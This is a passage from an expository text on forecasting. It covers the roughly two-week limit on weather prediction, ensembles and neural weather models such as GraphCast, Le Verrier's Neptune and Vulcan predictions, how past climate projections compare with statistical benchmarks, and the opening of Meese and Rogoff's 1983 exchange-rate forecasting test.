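The variable ε is the squared error divided by its maximum, the level at which the forecast is no closer to the real weather than a randomly chosen day would be. The term αε represents the exponential growth of large-scale errors. The constant β represents the errors that thunderstorms and other small-scale processes keep adding, however accurate the starting data are. The last factor slows the growth as the error nears its maximum.

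The table shows how much β affects the number of days until the squared error reaches half its maximum. It assumes, for illustration, that α is 0.462 per day, which doubles the error every three days, and that the squared error today starts at 1.7 percent of its maximum.

| Initial error compared with today | No small-scale errors (β = 0) | With small-scale errors (β = 0.001 per day) |
|---|---|---|
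| The same | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| Half | 11.8 | 10.9 |
| One tenth | 18.8 | 13.1 |
| One hundredth | 28.8 | 13.3 |
| None | No limit | 13.3 |

At today's level of error, β makes almost no difference. Once the initial error is very small, β keeps further reductions from extending the forecast range much. Zhang and colleagues estimate that halving the present initial error would extend the range by about two days. If every halving added two days, a tenfold reduction would add 6.6 days, but they found that it would add only three to five.

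### When a detailed forecast loses to climatology

Errors can be large without making a forecast worthless, so it takes a separate calculation to find when climatology wins. Let f be the forecast's departure from the long-run average and a the actual departure. Suppose the forecast has no bias and varies as much as the real weather does, so that f and a both have mean zero and variance σ². If r is the correlation between them, the mean squared error is

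MSE(forecast) = σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2σ²(1 − r)

Climatology always predicts a departure of zero, so its mean squared error is simply σ². The forecast's skill is therefore

SS = 1 − 2σ²(1 − r)/σ² = 2r − 1

Skill reaches zero when r, the correlation between forecast and outcome, falls to 0.5. At that point the squared error is half its maximum of 2σ². Below it, the forecast is less accurate than climatology, even though it still contains information. Suppose temperatures in some place typically differ from the average by 4 °C, and forecasts twelve days ahead have a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome. Those forecasts will have a typical error of 4.7 °C, compared with 4 °C for always forecasting the average. At r = 0, the typical error is 41 percent larger than climatology's, according to a forecasting guide by ECMWF (2015). Based on experience, the guide puts the end of useful skill for large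 weather patterns a little earlier, at a correlation of about 0.6.

A detailed forecast for day 12 does worse than the climatological average because it predicts storms and cold spells as strong as real ones, with little reason to expect them in those places on that day. The remedy is to shrink the predicted departures from the average, as Kahneman and Tversky recommended for the editor's sales forecast. Multiplying them by r works best, as the ECMWF (2015) guide shows. This reduces the mean squared error to σ²(1 − r²) and raises the skill to r². For a forecast with a correlation of 0.3, skill rises from −0.4 to 0.09.

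### Averaging over an ensemble

Weather centers improve on this correction by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts from the same model that start from slightly different estimates of current conditions, all consistent with the observations. The ensemble's average keeps a predicted departure from climatology where the forecasts agree, but moves toward climatology where they disagree, because their departures cancel. The amount of shrinking therefore varies by place and day with how predictable the weather is.

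In an ideal ensemble, each of the N members correlates r with the real weather and also with every other member. The average of the members then has a variance of σ²[r + (1 − r)/N], and its covariance with the real weather is rσ². The same algebra as before gives

MSE(average) = (1 + 1/N)(1 − r)σ²

With one member this is the 2σ²(1 − r) of a single forecast. With 50 members it is barely more than half of that.

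| Correlation of one member with reality | Skill of one member | Skill of one member after shrinking | Skill of the average of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | −0.40 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 0.0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

Real ensembles are not ideal, but averaging their members still improves forecasts considerably. ECMWF found in 2023–24 that the ensemble average was as good nine days ahead as a single member was seven days ahead. The comparison used the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of the weather pattern about 5 km up.

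If each member puts a storm in a different place, the ensemble average may show no storm. Forecasters therefore also use the ensemble to calculate probabilities, and the 2015 guide gives an example of their value. It rains on three days in ten, and two businesses each lose €100 if it rains when they are unprotected. Protection costs the first €20 a day and the second €60. Without a forecast, their lowest possible average costs, including losses, are €20 and €30 a day. A decent yes-or-no rain forecast lowers these to €16 and €28. Probabilities lower them to €10 and €24, because the first business can protect itself even when the risk of rain is small, and the second can wait until the risk is high.

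### How far ahead forecasts can go

Researchers distinguish two limits on how far ahead weather can be forecast: a practical limit, which applies with today's models and observations, and an intrinsic limit, which would remain even with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect starting conditions. To estimate both, Zhang and colleagues used ECMWF's model to run two sets of 20-day forecasts, each with ten forecasts from each of six dates in December 2015 and June 2016. In one set, the starting conditions for each date varied by as much as the uncertainty in today's estimates, and in the other by a tenth of that.

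With today's uncertainty about the starting conditions, the forecast runs became as different from one another as they could get after 10 to 12 days. With a tenth of that uncertainty, this took 14 to 15 days. The estimated practical limit for midlatitude weather is about ten days, and the estimated intrinsic limit is about two weeks. In one case, the 15-day forecast missed a cold spell in northern Europe in January 2016. A second run with a tiny change at the start predicted extreme cold across most of the United States, where temperatures were normal or slightly mild. Features under 200 km across have a much shorter limit of less than three days.

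Craig and Selz's *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction* separates the effect of the model from that of the starting estimate. By their measure, ECMWF's forecasts are useful for about 7 days. A perfect model with today's starting estimates would extend that to 8.5 days, and adding nearly perfect starting estimates would extend it to 13. Most of the possible gain would therefore come from better starting estimates rather than a better model. Their practical limit is shorter than Zhang's mainly because the two teams measure it differently.

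About three quarters of the progress in ECMWF's forecasts between 2002 and 2018 came from better models and from getting more out of the observations. Craig and Selz compare the actual forecasts with forecasts made for the same years by a single, unchanging system. The actual forecasts gained 1.1 days of lead time. Those from the unchanging system gained 0.3, which must come from better observations, since nothing else changed.

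The butterfly effect, the popular name for Lorenz's limit, plays little part in today's forecast failures. In *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022) reduced the initial error in 12 real cases in steps, down to a thousandth of its present size. Rapid error growth from small scales dominated only after they had cut the initial error by about 90 percent. Forecasts now fail mostly because of errors in the large-scale pattern. Durran and Gingrich (2014) reached a similar conclusion for smaller weather systems after simulating two winter storms.

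All these estimates of the intrinsic limit compare runs of a model with other runs of the same model, so they are right only if errors grow in the model as they do in the atmosphere. Zhang and colleagues suspect that finer models would show faster error growth and a somewhat shorter limit, but they admit that the opposite is possible.

The two-week limit applies only to the weather at a given place and time. Bauer and colleagues put the limit for large-scale weather patterns at about a month, and forecasters can predict the sea temperature swings of El Niño three or four months ahead. Averages over long periods and large areas can be predictable even when individual days are not, so the limit on weather forecasts does not rule out climate projections.

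### Four-week forecasts made with knowledge of the future

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) presents the strongest recent challenge to the two-week limit. The study used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network that forecasts the weather without explicit equations of physics. Researchers can calculate exactly how a small change to any number in GraphCast's starting state would change its forecast. Vonich and Hakim ran a forecast from the usual estimate of the atmosphere, compared it with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this hundreds of times.

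They did this for 732 start times, two for every day of 2020. Fitting each starting state to the following 14 days of weather cut the squared error at ten days by 86 percent on average, and by at least 77 percent in every case. For 61 of the start times, they fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather, and the resulting forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height kept a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual height for 27.5 days.

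Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because Vonich and Hakim found the starting states using the weather the forecasts were supposed to predict. The 27.5 days fall within the 32 days they had fitted, so the result is not out of sample. They present it as proof that such starting states exist, and say that finding them in real time remains an open problem.

Their own results suggest it will be hard. The average of the 732 corrections looks physically sensible because it strengthens a tropical circulation that the usual estimates seem to make too weak. But adding it to every starting state improved the forecasts by only 1 to 2 percent. Nearly all the gain came from adjustments specific to each case, which they could calculate only because they knew what happened next.

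It is also unclear whether the adjusted starting states are closer to the truth or only offset GraphCast's own errors. To test this, Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to Pangu-Weather, a different neural network. At four days the error fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. Part of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather cannot use all the information in the adjusted states. In their earlier study of a single heat wave, *Predictability limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave from deep-learning sensitivity analysis* (2024), Vonich and Hakim had found that the adjustments worked about as well in Pangu-Weather as in GraphCast, and took this as a sign that model error hardly mattered. The much larger sample in the newer study did not bear this out.

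A more basic objection is that neural networks of this kind do not reproduce the process behind Lorenz's limit. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, ran pairs of forecasts from very slightly different starting conditions. In a physics-based model, the differences grew very quickly at first, as Lorenz's argument implies. Pangu-Weather did not show this rapid growth, which would imply that better measurement could extend forecasts indefinitely. Selz later reported the same failure in GraphCast and two other models.

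Vonich and Hakim reply that they compared their forecasts with the real atmosphere, not with another model run. If small-scale errors destroyed all predictability within two weeks, they argue, no starting state should produce a good four-week forecast. Perhaps the small scales affect the large ones less than Lorenz thought, in which case the absence of rapid error growth in the neural networks is not a flaw.

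If a model reproduces past weather from a starting state chosen with hindsight, that is weaker evidence of long-range predictability than finding such a state without seeing the outcome. A chaotic model responds strongly to tiny changes in its starting state, so someone who knows the outcome can choose changes that steer the model along the path the weather took. This could work even if part of that path depended on small disturbances that nobody could have measured on the first day. For now, about two weeks remains the best estimate of how far ahead anyone could forecast the weather on a particular day, though the intrinsic limit is less certain than it seemed a few years ago.

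### Forecasting without equations

The success of models like GraphCast raises the question of whether forecasters need an explicit mechanism. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained *GraphCast* on global weather from 1979 to 2017. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and then uses its own output to predict the next six hours. On weather from 2018, it beat ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast on 90 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and horizon. A ten-day forecast took less than a minute, compared with about an hour for the physics-based model.

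Part of this advantage could come from smoothing. A network trained to minimize squared error learns to smooth out whatever it cannot predict, which raises its skill much as shrinking a forecast does. Lam and colleagues tested this by smoothing both sets of forecasts by the amount that minimized their error, and GraphCast was still more accurate on 88 percent of the combinations. Smoothing alone therefore does not explain its lead, although its longer-range forecasts are blurrier than real weather.

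Learned models are now part of routine forecasting. ECMWF put its AIFS model into operation in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. It still runs its physics-based model alongside them, and its *Forecaster User Guide* for the period after May 2026 covers both kinds.

The learned models replace the equations in only one of the three steps, the calculation forward in time. As Palmer points out, they still train on and start from global states that a physics-based model helped to produce. GraphCast, for example, was trained on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather in which a physics-based model fills the gaps between old observations to give a complete record of the atmosphere.

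The networks are also hard to classify as forecasting from either mechanisms or base rates. GraphCast has learned how one state of the atmosphere turns into the next, which is a large part of what the equations describe. It does not look up how often it rained after similar days. But nobody wrote down what it learned, and that knowledge is hard to read from the network. Its 39 years of training data contain about 57,000 six-hour steps, each an example of the same physics. With so many examples of a short step, a forecaster can get the benefit of a causal account without having an explicit one.

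The butterfly test shows where the neural networks stop working. Every starting state in their training data contains errors about as large as today's, so the data include no examples of how the weather develops from a start a thousand times more accurate. Physics-based models can at least produce an estimate, because their equations do not depend on anyone having observed that case.

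## Well-measured mechanisms: planetary orbits and global warming

In 1846, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an undiscovered planet must be, and observers found Neptune there. In 1859, he used the same kind of reasoning to infer a planet closer to the Sun than Mercury. Astronomers named it Vulcan and searched for it for decades, but it does not exist. Le Verrier based both forecasts on Newton's law of gravity, the best-tested scientific law of the time, so something other than his ability must explain why only one succeeded.

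### Neptune and Vulcan

Uranus moved slightly faster than calculated until about 1822 and slightly slower afterward. Le Verrier assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and used the size and timing of these errors to calculate the planet's position, which no base rate could have supplied. Johann Galle in Berlin received Le Verrier's letter on September 23, 1846, and found Neptune that night, about one degree from the predicted spot.

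Le Verrier's forecast got Neptune's position right but its mass and orbit wrong. The planet he predicted was about twice as heavy as Neptune and a fifth farther from the Sun, and its orbit took 217 years instead of 165. A heavy planet far away pulls on Uranus much as a lighter, closer one does, so the two errors largely offset each other during the decades for which he had good data. In a different century, his published orbit would have put the planet in the wrong part of the sky.

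Mercury's orbit slowly rotates. The pull of the known planets explains most of the rotation, but Le Verrier found that it left 38 arcseconds per century unexplained, about a fiftieth of the Moon's apparent width. He proposed a planet, or a swarm of small bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor then reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, and Le Verrier calculated an orbit for it. Astronomers looked for the planet, named Vulcan, during eclipses and on dates when it might cross the Sun again, but never confirmed a sighting.

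Einstein explained the leftover rotation in 1915. In general relativity, an orbit rotates by an extra

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

radians per revolution, where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the orbit's average radius and e its departure from a circle. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds per revolution. Mercury makes 415 revolutions in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds, the value that later measurements had settled on. For Uranus the effect is about 0.002 arcseconds per century, far too small for anyone to have noticed. Newton's law was accurate enough where Le Verrier first used it and slightly wrong where he used it next.

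Nobody could have known this in 1859. Some astronomers had wondered whether gravity departs from Newton's law, but they had wondered the same about Uranus, and the discovery of Neptune had proved them wrong. Earlier puzzles about the Moon, Jupiter and Saturn had also all been explained within Newton's theory, so the base rate favored Vulcan too, and an outside view would have led to the same mistake as the inside view.

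Le Verrier could have seen, though, that the evidence for Vulcan was much less specific than the evidence from Uranus had been. The errors in Uranus's predicted position changed over time in a way that indicated where in the sky to look for an unseen planet. Mercury's error grew at a single steady rate, which a small planet close to Mercury or a larger one closer to the Sun would explain equally well. By about 1880, after several failed searches, a cautious astronomer should have had serious doubts about Vulcan, even without a better theory.

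### Why decades of warming are easier to forecast than next month's weather

A forecast of global warming also applies well-established physics to a case that nobody has observed. The two-week limit on detailed weather forecasts does not apply to it. Keenlyside (2011), in *Commentary on “Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change”*, explains that a long-range climate projection gets its accuracy from outside influences, such as greenhouse gases that change how much heat the planet retains, rather than from the starting state of the atmosphere. People can predict in January that July will be warmer for the same reason.

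The starting state still matters for a few years, because heat moves between the ocean and the air. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, can add about 0.1 °C to a year's global temperature. This variation does not keep growing, while the warming from greenhouse gases adds up. Suppose temperature rises by b degrees a year and individual years scatter around that trend by a typical amount s, independently of each other. A forecaster who starts from this year's temperature and adds the correct trend has a skill against no change of

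SS = (bt)² / [(bt)² + 2s²]

after t years. The table uses b = 0.02 °C and s = 0.1 °C, and adds a forecaster whose trend is 50 percent too fast.

| Years ahead | Skill with the correct trend | Skill with a trend 50% too fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

Global warming forecasts become more skillful at longer horizons, unlike weather forecasts. Success depends on whether the effect of the known cause grows faster than the errors, so a short horizon is not always necessary.

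### Separating the physics from the emissions

Climate scientists measure the push toward warming as forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance in watts per square meter. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air gives a forcing of about 3.7. The transient climate response (TCR) is how much the planet has warmed by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, if the doubling happens gradually. For steady changes over several decades, a simple relation works well:

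warming = TCR × forcing / 3.7

The forcing in this relation is better measured than the TCR. Laboratory measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation constrain the forcing quite closely. The TCR also depends on clouds, water vapor and how fast the ocean takes up heat. The latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives it a likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 °C.

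A projection can go wrong in the TCR, which is physics, or in the forcing, which depends mostly on what people emit. Suppose that over 30 years the forcing rises by 1.11 and the planet warms by 0.54 °C, which implies a TCR of 1.8 °C. Two forecasters had made these projections:

| | TCR | Projected forcing | Projected warming | Warming with the actual forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.0 °C | 1.85 | 1.00 °C | 0.60 °C |
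| Ben | 2.7 °C | 0.74 | 0.54 °C | 0.81 °C |
| Outcome | 1.8 °C | 1.11 | 0.54 °C | |

Ana's forecast was 0.46 °C too high, but 0.40 °C of that came from overestimating emissions. With the correct emissions, her projection would have been only 0.06 °C too high. Ben's forecast was exactly right because he overestimated the planet's sensitivity and underestimated emissions, and the two errors cancelled. If emissions had followed the path he expected, his forecast would have been too high.

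### Seventeen projections

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, scored old projections in both ways. They searched for every paper from before the early 1990s that gave future values for both temperature and carbon dioxide, and found 14 projections in 11 papers. They added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports and compared each of the 17 with what happened up to 2017 or the projection's last year, whichever came first. The sample includes failures because they chose the projections without regard to success.

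Ten of the 17 matched the observed warming within the margin of error, four were too warm, and three were too cool. When Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming per unit of forcing instead, 14 matched. The average skill relative to a no-change forecast was 0.69 by either measure. Their score uses unsquared errors, so 0.69 means an error about 31 percent as large as that of the no-change forecast. With squared errors, the skill would be about 0.90.

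| Projection | Skill on temperature | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Mitchell, like several other modelers of the 1970s, assumed that the air warms at once in response to carbon dioxide. This ignored the time it takes to heat the ocean and made his modeled planet too sensitive. These modelers also left out methane and other greenhouse gases, which made the forcing too low. The errors offset each other, much as Le Verrier's had. Wallace Broecker, who made one of the accurate projections in 1975, later published an article titled "When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons".

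The worst temperature projection, by Rasool and Schneider, contained a physical error. Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, attributes the error mainly to how they treated the stratosphere and water vapor. Schneider identified the problem in 1975, and his 1981 projection with Thompson was much more accurate.

James Hansen's 1988 projections are the most disputed, partly because he presented them to the US Congress. He gave three scenarios for emissions and called the middle one, B, perhaps the most plausible. Scenario B overestimated the warming by about 54 percent. Its forcing grew 27 percent faster than actual forcing did, and 1.54 / 1.27 is about 1.21, so the projection was still about 21 percent too warm for its forcing. Part of this remainder comes from comparing air temperatures in the model with measurements of the sea surface,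 which warms a little more slowly, and the rest is within the margin of error. Hausfather and colleagues attribute most of the overshoot to the emissions, but by this arithmetic emissions account for only a little over half of it.

Scenario C's temperature forecast was more accurate than Scenario B's, even though Scenario C wrongly assumed that forcing would stop rising after 2000. Judging the scenarios by temperature alone would therefore have favored the one with the least realistic emissions.

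In a comment on Schmidt's article, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. said the study confirmed what had long been obvious, that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". He was right about the unconditional forecast. But that does not show that the physics was badly wrong, and anyone deciding how much to cut emissions needed the conditional projection. Correcting for forcing, however, relies on estimates of the actual forcing, which are uncertain mainly because of aerosols (fine particles that mostly cool the planet). The wider the uncertainty, the more easily a projection counts as consistent with observations.

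The 17 projections are also far from independent tests, because most of them cover overlapping decades of the same planet's warming. Still, the early ones forecast something unusual. In the early 1970s the world seemed to have been cooling for decades, so extrapolating the recent trend would have given little or no warming. The modelers beat the best simple benchmarks available at the time.

### The challenge from forecasting researchers

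Once the warming was well under way, a forecaster could extend the trend, which gave physics-based forecasts a harder benchmark to beat. Researchers who study forecasting methods began with a much weaker benchmark, the assumption that temperatures would not change. In 2007, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong judged that the IPCC had violated 72 of the 89 forecasting principles they considered relevant. Armstrong also challenged former US vice president Al Gore to a ten-year bet that temperatures would stay closer to their 2007 level than to the IPCC's projected rise.

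Gavin Schmidt (2007), in *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast*, replied that climate modelers do test their models out of sample and had, for example, correctly forecast the cooling after the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. He called the proposed bet "essentially a bet on year to year weather noise". By December 2012, the no-change forecast was ahead in 40 of the first 60 months. This is weak evidence, because the two forecasts were only 0.15 °C apart after five years.

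Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009), in *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making*, made the full case for forecasting no change in global temperature. Using each year's temperature since 1850 as the forecast for later years gave an average error of only 0.18 °C after 20 years and 0.24 °C after 50. They argued that these errors were so small that even a perfect forecast would have little added practical value, and predicted that every remaining year of the century would be within 0.5 °C of 2008.

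They also tested the IPCC's projected rise of 0.03 °C a year. Over 1992–2008, its errors were 16 percent smaller than those of the no-change forecast. They considered that period too short a test, so they applied the same rate to 1851–1975, and its errors were more than seven times larger than those of the no-change forecast.

The longer test leaves out the mechanism. The IPCC had projected 0.03 °C a year only for the emissions it expected after 1990. From 1850 to 1975, carbon dioxide rose from about 285 to 331 parts per million, or 0.22 of a doubling. With a TCR of 1.8 °C, that implies about 0.4 °C of warming in 125 years, or 0.003 °C a year, which is a tenth of the rate Green and colleagues tested.

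Fildes and Kourentzes (2011), in *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change*, set up a fairer contest. They compared ten-year forecasts from a climate model at Britain's Hadley Centre with several statistical methods. For 1992–2007 the average errors were:

- No change: 0.202 °C
- The climate model: 0.127 °C
- A neural network that used only past temperatures: 0.098 °C
- A neural network that also used carbon dioxide emissions: 0.088 °C
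- Holt's method, which extends the recent trend: 0.088 °C

The climate model easily beat a no-change forecast but lost to a simple trend line that takes seconds to compute. Combining Holt's forecasts with the model's reduced the model's error by 18 percent, so the model was missing something about the recent trend. Part of the error may come from how its operators entered the starting conditions. As *vv for a forecasting system* (2010) points out, a test like this evaluates the whole forecasting process, from collecting the data to interpreting the output, and cannot isolate the physics.

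Keenlyside objected that the rankings depended heavily on the period and the horizon, and the results support him. There were only 16 test years, and over 1948–2007 Holt's method did worse than a forecast of no change. For forecasts 20 years ahead over 1978–2007, its error was 0.306 °C, slightly worse than the 0.273 °C for no change, while the neural network that used emissions had an error of 0.131 °C. Information about the cause seems to have mattered more at the longer horizon.

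The two sides also disagreed about what a ten-year test shows. Fildes and Kourentzes thought it implausible that models with poor accuracy over a decade would do well over longer periods. Keenlyside replied that different processes dominate at different horizons. He was right, at least in principle, because a forecaster who is poor at predicting the ocean's natural swings can still be good at predicting the trend that eventually outgrows them.

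In *Evidence-Based Forecasting for Climate Change*, an unpublished reply, Green, Soon and Armstrong (2013) averaged the errors of six of the statistical methods and found that a forecast of no change did slightly better. They wanted forecasters to leave out causes almost entirely, and noted that temperature had a correlation of 0.86 with carbon dioxide and 0.84 with US postal rates. However, physicists can measure how carbon dioxide traps heat without using the temperature record, and postage has no comparable mechanism. The comparison with postage would be a good objection if the correlation were the main evidence.

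Their other argument was that temperatures over the past 800,000 years rose and fell without a lasting trend. Carbon dioxide stayed below about 300 parts per million throughout that period, and it is now well above 400. Whether the period is a fair reference class for today's climate therefore depends on how much carbon dioxide affects temperature, which was the point in dispute.

### How the forecasts turned out

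Temperatures have since risen more than the no-change forecast allowed. The current version of the Hadley Centre's temperature series puts 2008 at about 0.47 °C above the 1961–1990 average, and the Climatic Research Unit's *HadCRUT5 Analysis* puts 2025 at 1.05 °C above it. The difference is nearly 0.6 °C, so the forecast that every year would stay within 0.5 °C of 2008 failed with three quarters of the century left. Both 2023 and 2024 were warmer than 2025, so the forecast failed in those years too.

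The Climatic Research Unit's *Global Temperature 2025* reports that El Niño's influence had weakened by 2025, so El Niño was not the reason for that year's warmth. This makes 2025 a better guide to the underlying warming than the two years before it. November 2026 would be a less fair test because it fell during a record El Niño. Hausfather (2026), in *The first month above 2C*, reports that the month was 2.05 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century in one leading dataset, and that 0.59 °C of this was above the long-term trend.

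Fildes and Kourentzes had also published forecasts for 2017 and 2027, starting from 2007. Drawing a straight line between those two dates gives the following forecasts for 2025:

| Method | Change from 2007 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Neural network, past temperatures only | −0.29 °C |
| No change | 0.00 °C |
| Neural network with emissions | +0.31 °C |
| Climate models, IPCC's 2007 report | +0.32 °C |
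| Holt's trend | +0.47 °C |
| Outcome | about +0.45 °C |

(The outcome uses the current temperature series for both years. The older version put 2007 about 0.2 °C lower, so mixing the two would exaggerate the warming.)

The trend line again came closest, though a single year can easily be 0.1 °C off the trend, and the climate models were clearly better than a forecast of no change. The neural network that used only past temperatures had been one of the most accurate methods over 1992–2007, but it then predicted cooling, which its record gave no reason to expect. A forecaster who understood the mechanism would have had reason in 2007 to reject the network's forecast and to trust the trend line, whereas the trend line itself gave no reason to expect the warming to continue.

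So the physics helped most in the 1970s, when there was no trend to extend. Since then, its forecasts of global temperature a decade or two ahead have been about as accurate as good extrapolation, or slightly less. The physics would become more valuable again if emissions changed sharply, because a trend line can't account for that.

### What climate models still get wrong

Global temperature is the easiest test for a climate model, because it depends mainly on the planet's total energy balance. Where the heat goes also depends on winds and ocean currents. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well models reproduce many past trends. The models do well on average temperature, Arctic warming and the total water vapor in the air. They get the direction right but the size wrong for several other trends, including the growing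 contrast between wet and dry parts of the tropics.

Climate models fail most clearly in the tropical Pacific. Most models show the eastern part warming more than the western part in recent decades, but the opposite happened. Only one of 495 simulations had a trend as strong as the observed average. The models also miss the strengthening of the winter jet stream over the North Atlantic, the speed of summer warming in western and central Europe, and the lack of any rise in humidity near the ground in dry regions.

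Some of the successes may again involve offsetting errors. One study found that simulations matched the loss of Arctic sea ice only if they overestimated global warming. But some apparent failures were due to measurement errors. Early satellite and balloon records showed much less warming in the lower atmosphere than the models did, and the gap narrowed as researchers corrected those records.

Simpson and colleagues warn that the list of failures may be biased, because mismatches are easier to publish than matches and anyone who checks enough trends will find some mismatches by chance. The Pacific problem is too large for these biases to explain. CMIP (2026), the project that coordinates comparisons between climate models, reports that models with finer grids do better in the Pacific, though researchers have tested only a few so far.

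Simple methods can be much more accurate than climate models for local forecasts. Fildes and Kourentzes compared the average of several climate models with actual temperatures in six places, including Athens and Khartoum. Ten years ahead, its errors were 2.7 times those of a forecast of no change. The comparison is hard on the models because their simulations did not start from observed conditions, but it shows that accurate physics for the whole planet does not give a usable forecast for one city.

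### Popper's conditions and Northcott's comparison

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that science mostly yields conditional predictions, and that scientists can turn these into unconditional long-range forecasts only for systems that are "well-isolated, stationary, and recurrent". Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system meets these conditions. Popper used the argument against Marxists and others who claimed to know where history was going, since human society does not meet them.

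The prediction of Neptune fits Popper's account, but the failed prediction of Vulcan shows that his conditions are not enough. Mercury's orbit is highly isolated and regular, yet Le Verrier's forecast failed because Newton's law of gravitation was slightly wrong. Popper's conditions don't cover whether the forecaster understands the system correctly.

Global warming is the harder case for Popper. The climate is not isolated from human activity, its average state is changing, and nothing quite like the present rise in carbon dioxide has happened before. He could reply that he allowed conditional predictions, which climate projections are, and that the unconditional part, forecasting carbon dioxide, did go badly. Most of the old projections overestimated future carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million. Yet 10 of the 17 were consistent with observed temperatures without any correction,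 and only some of them owed this to offsetting errors. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, so the amount there changes slowly even when emissions change quickly. This meant a forecaster could be quite wrong about society and still not very wrong about forcing over the next 30 years.

In *Big data and prediction* (2020), the philosopher of science Robert Northcott compared predictions of elections, weather, economic growth, and the effects of policies based on economic experiments. Weather forecasts had improved greatly while forecasts of economic growth had not, and more data had not closed the gap. On this kind of account, prediction needs causes that keep working in the same way and enough measurements to know the state of the system. Having many chances to test and adjust a method also helps.

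The first condition holds for both planets and the climate. Carbon dioxide, for example, absorbs the same wavelengths today as it did in 1970. The value of repeated testing is less obvious. Weather forecasters learn from their errors every day, but Simpson and colleagues point out that climate modelers have to wait years or decades to check a projection. The projections of global temperature still did well because most of the relevant physics could be checked in other ways. The lack of quick feedback is a more serious problem for regional winds and ocean currents, where modelers rely more on approximations and their models do worst.

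## Economic models that lost to a forecast of no change

In 1983 Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff found that the leading exchange rate models of the day could not beat the assumption that a rate would stay where it was. Later research has only partly reversed that result. The models failed even though exchange rates seem better suited to mechanism-based forecasting than the climate does. Economists have detailed theories of what moves one currency against another, and traders who forecast well make a lot of money. New prices also arrive every few seconds, so forecasters soon learn whether they were right.

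### What the models said

The major currencies began to float in March 1973, and within a few years economists had three main models of what set their value. All three treat an exchange rate as the relative price of two kinds of money. If the supply of dollars grows faster than the supply of German marks, a mark should cost more dollars. If American incomes grow faster than German ones, people need more dollars for their purchases, and a mark should cost fewer.

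The flexible-price model assumes prices adjust at once, so a basket of goods costs the same in both countries when priced in the same currency, a condition called purchasing power parity. In the sticky-price model, prices adjust slowly, and a rise in American interest rates can strengthen the dollar for a while by attracting foreign investors. The third model, by Peter Hooper and John Morton, adds the trade balance, because a country that keeps importing more than it exports should end up with a weaker currency.

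One equation covers all three:

s = a₀ + a₁(m − m\*) + a₂(y − y\*) + a₃(r − r\*) + a₄(π − π\*) + a₅TB + a₆TB\* + u

Here s is the logarithm of the dollar price of the foreign currency, m and y are the logarithms of the money supply and real income, r is the short-term interest rate, π is expected long-run inflation, TB is the cumulative trade balance, and u is the part of s the model doesn't explain. An asterisk marks the foreign country's figure. In theory a₁ equals 1, so a 2 percent increase in the supply of dollars raises the dollar price of a mark by 2 percent. The flexible-price model sets a₄, a₅ and a₆ to zero, the sticky-price model sets only a₅ and a₆ to zero, and the Hooper–Morton model keeps every term.

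### The 1983 test

These equations described past exchange rates reasonably well. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested them out of sample. They estimated each model on data from March 1973 to November 1976 and forecast the dollar's value one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They then added one month of data at a time, estimating the models again and making new forecasts each time, until June 1981.

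The models needed the next year's money supplies, incomes and interest rates to forecast the mark a year ahead, and Meese and Rogoff gave them the actual figures. The forecasts were therefore conditional projections, scored as leniently as a climate projection corrected for actual emissions. A model could fail only by getting the effect of its inputs wrong or by leaving something out.

The table shows typical errors (root mean squared errors) for forecasts twelve months ahead, roughly in percent. It covers a variant that uses price levels instead of money supplies and incomes. Meese and Rogoff tried this variant because the relationship between money and prices had become unstable.

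| Exchange rate | No change | Flexible-price | Sticky-price | Hooper–Morton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Dollar/yen | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
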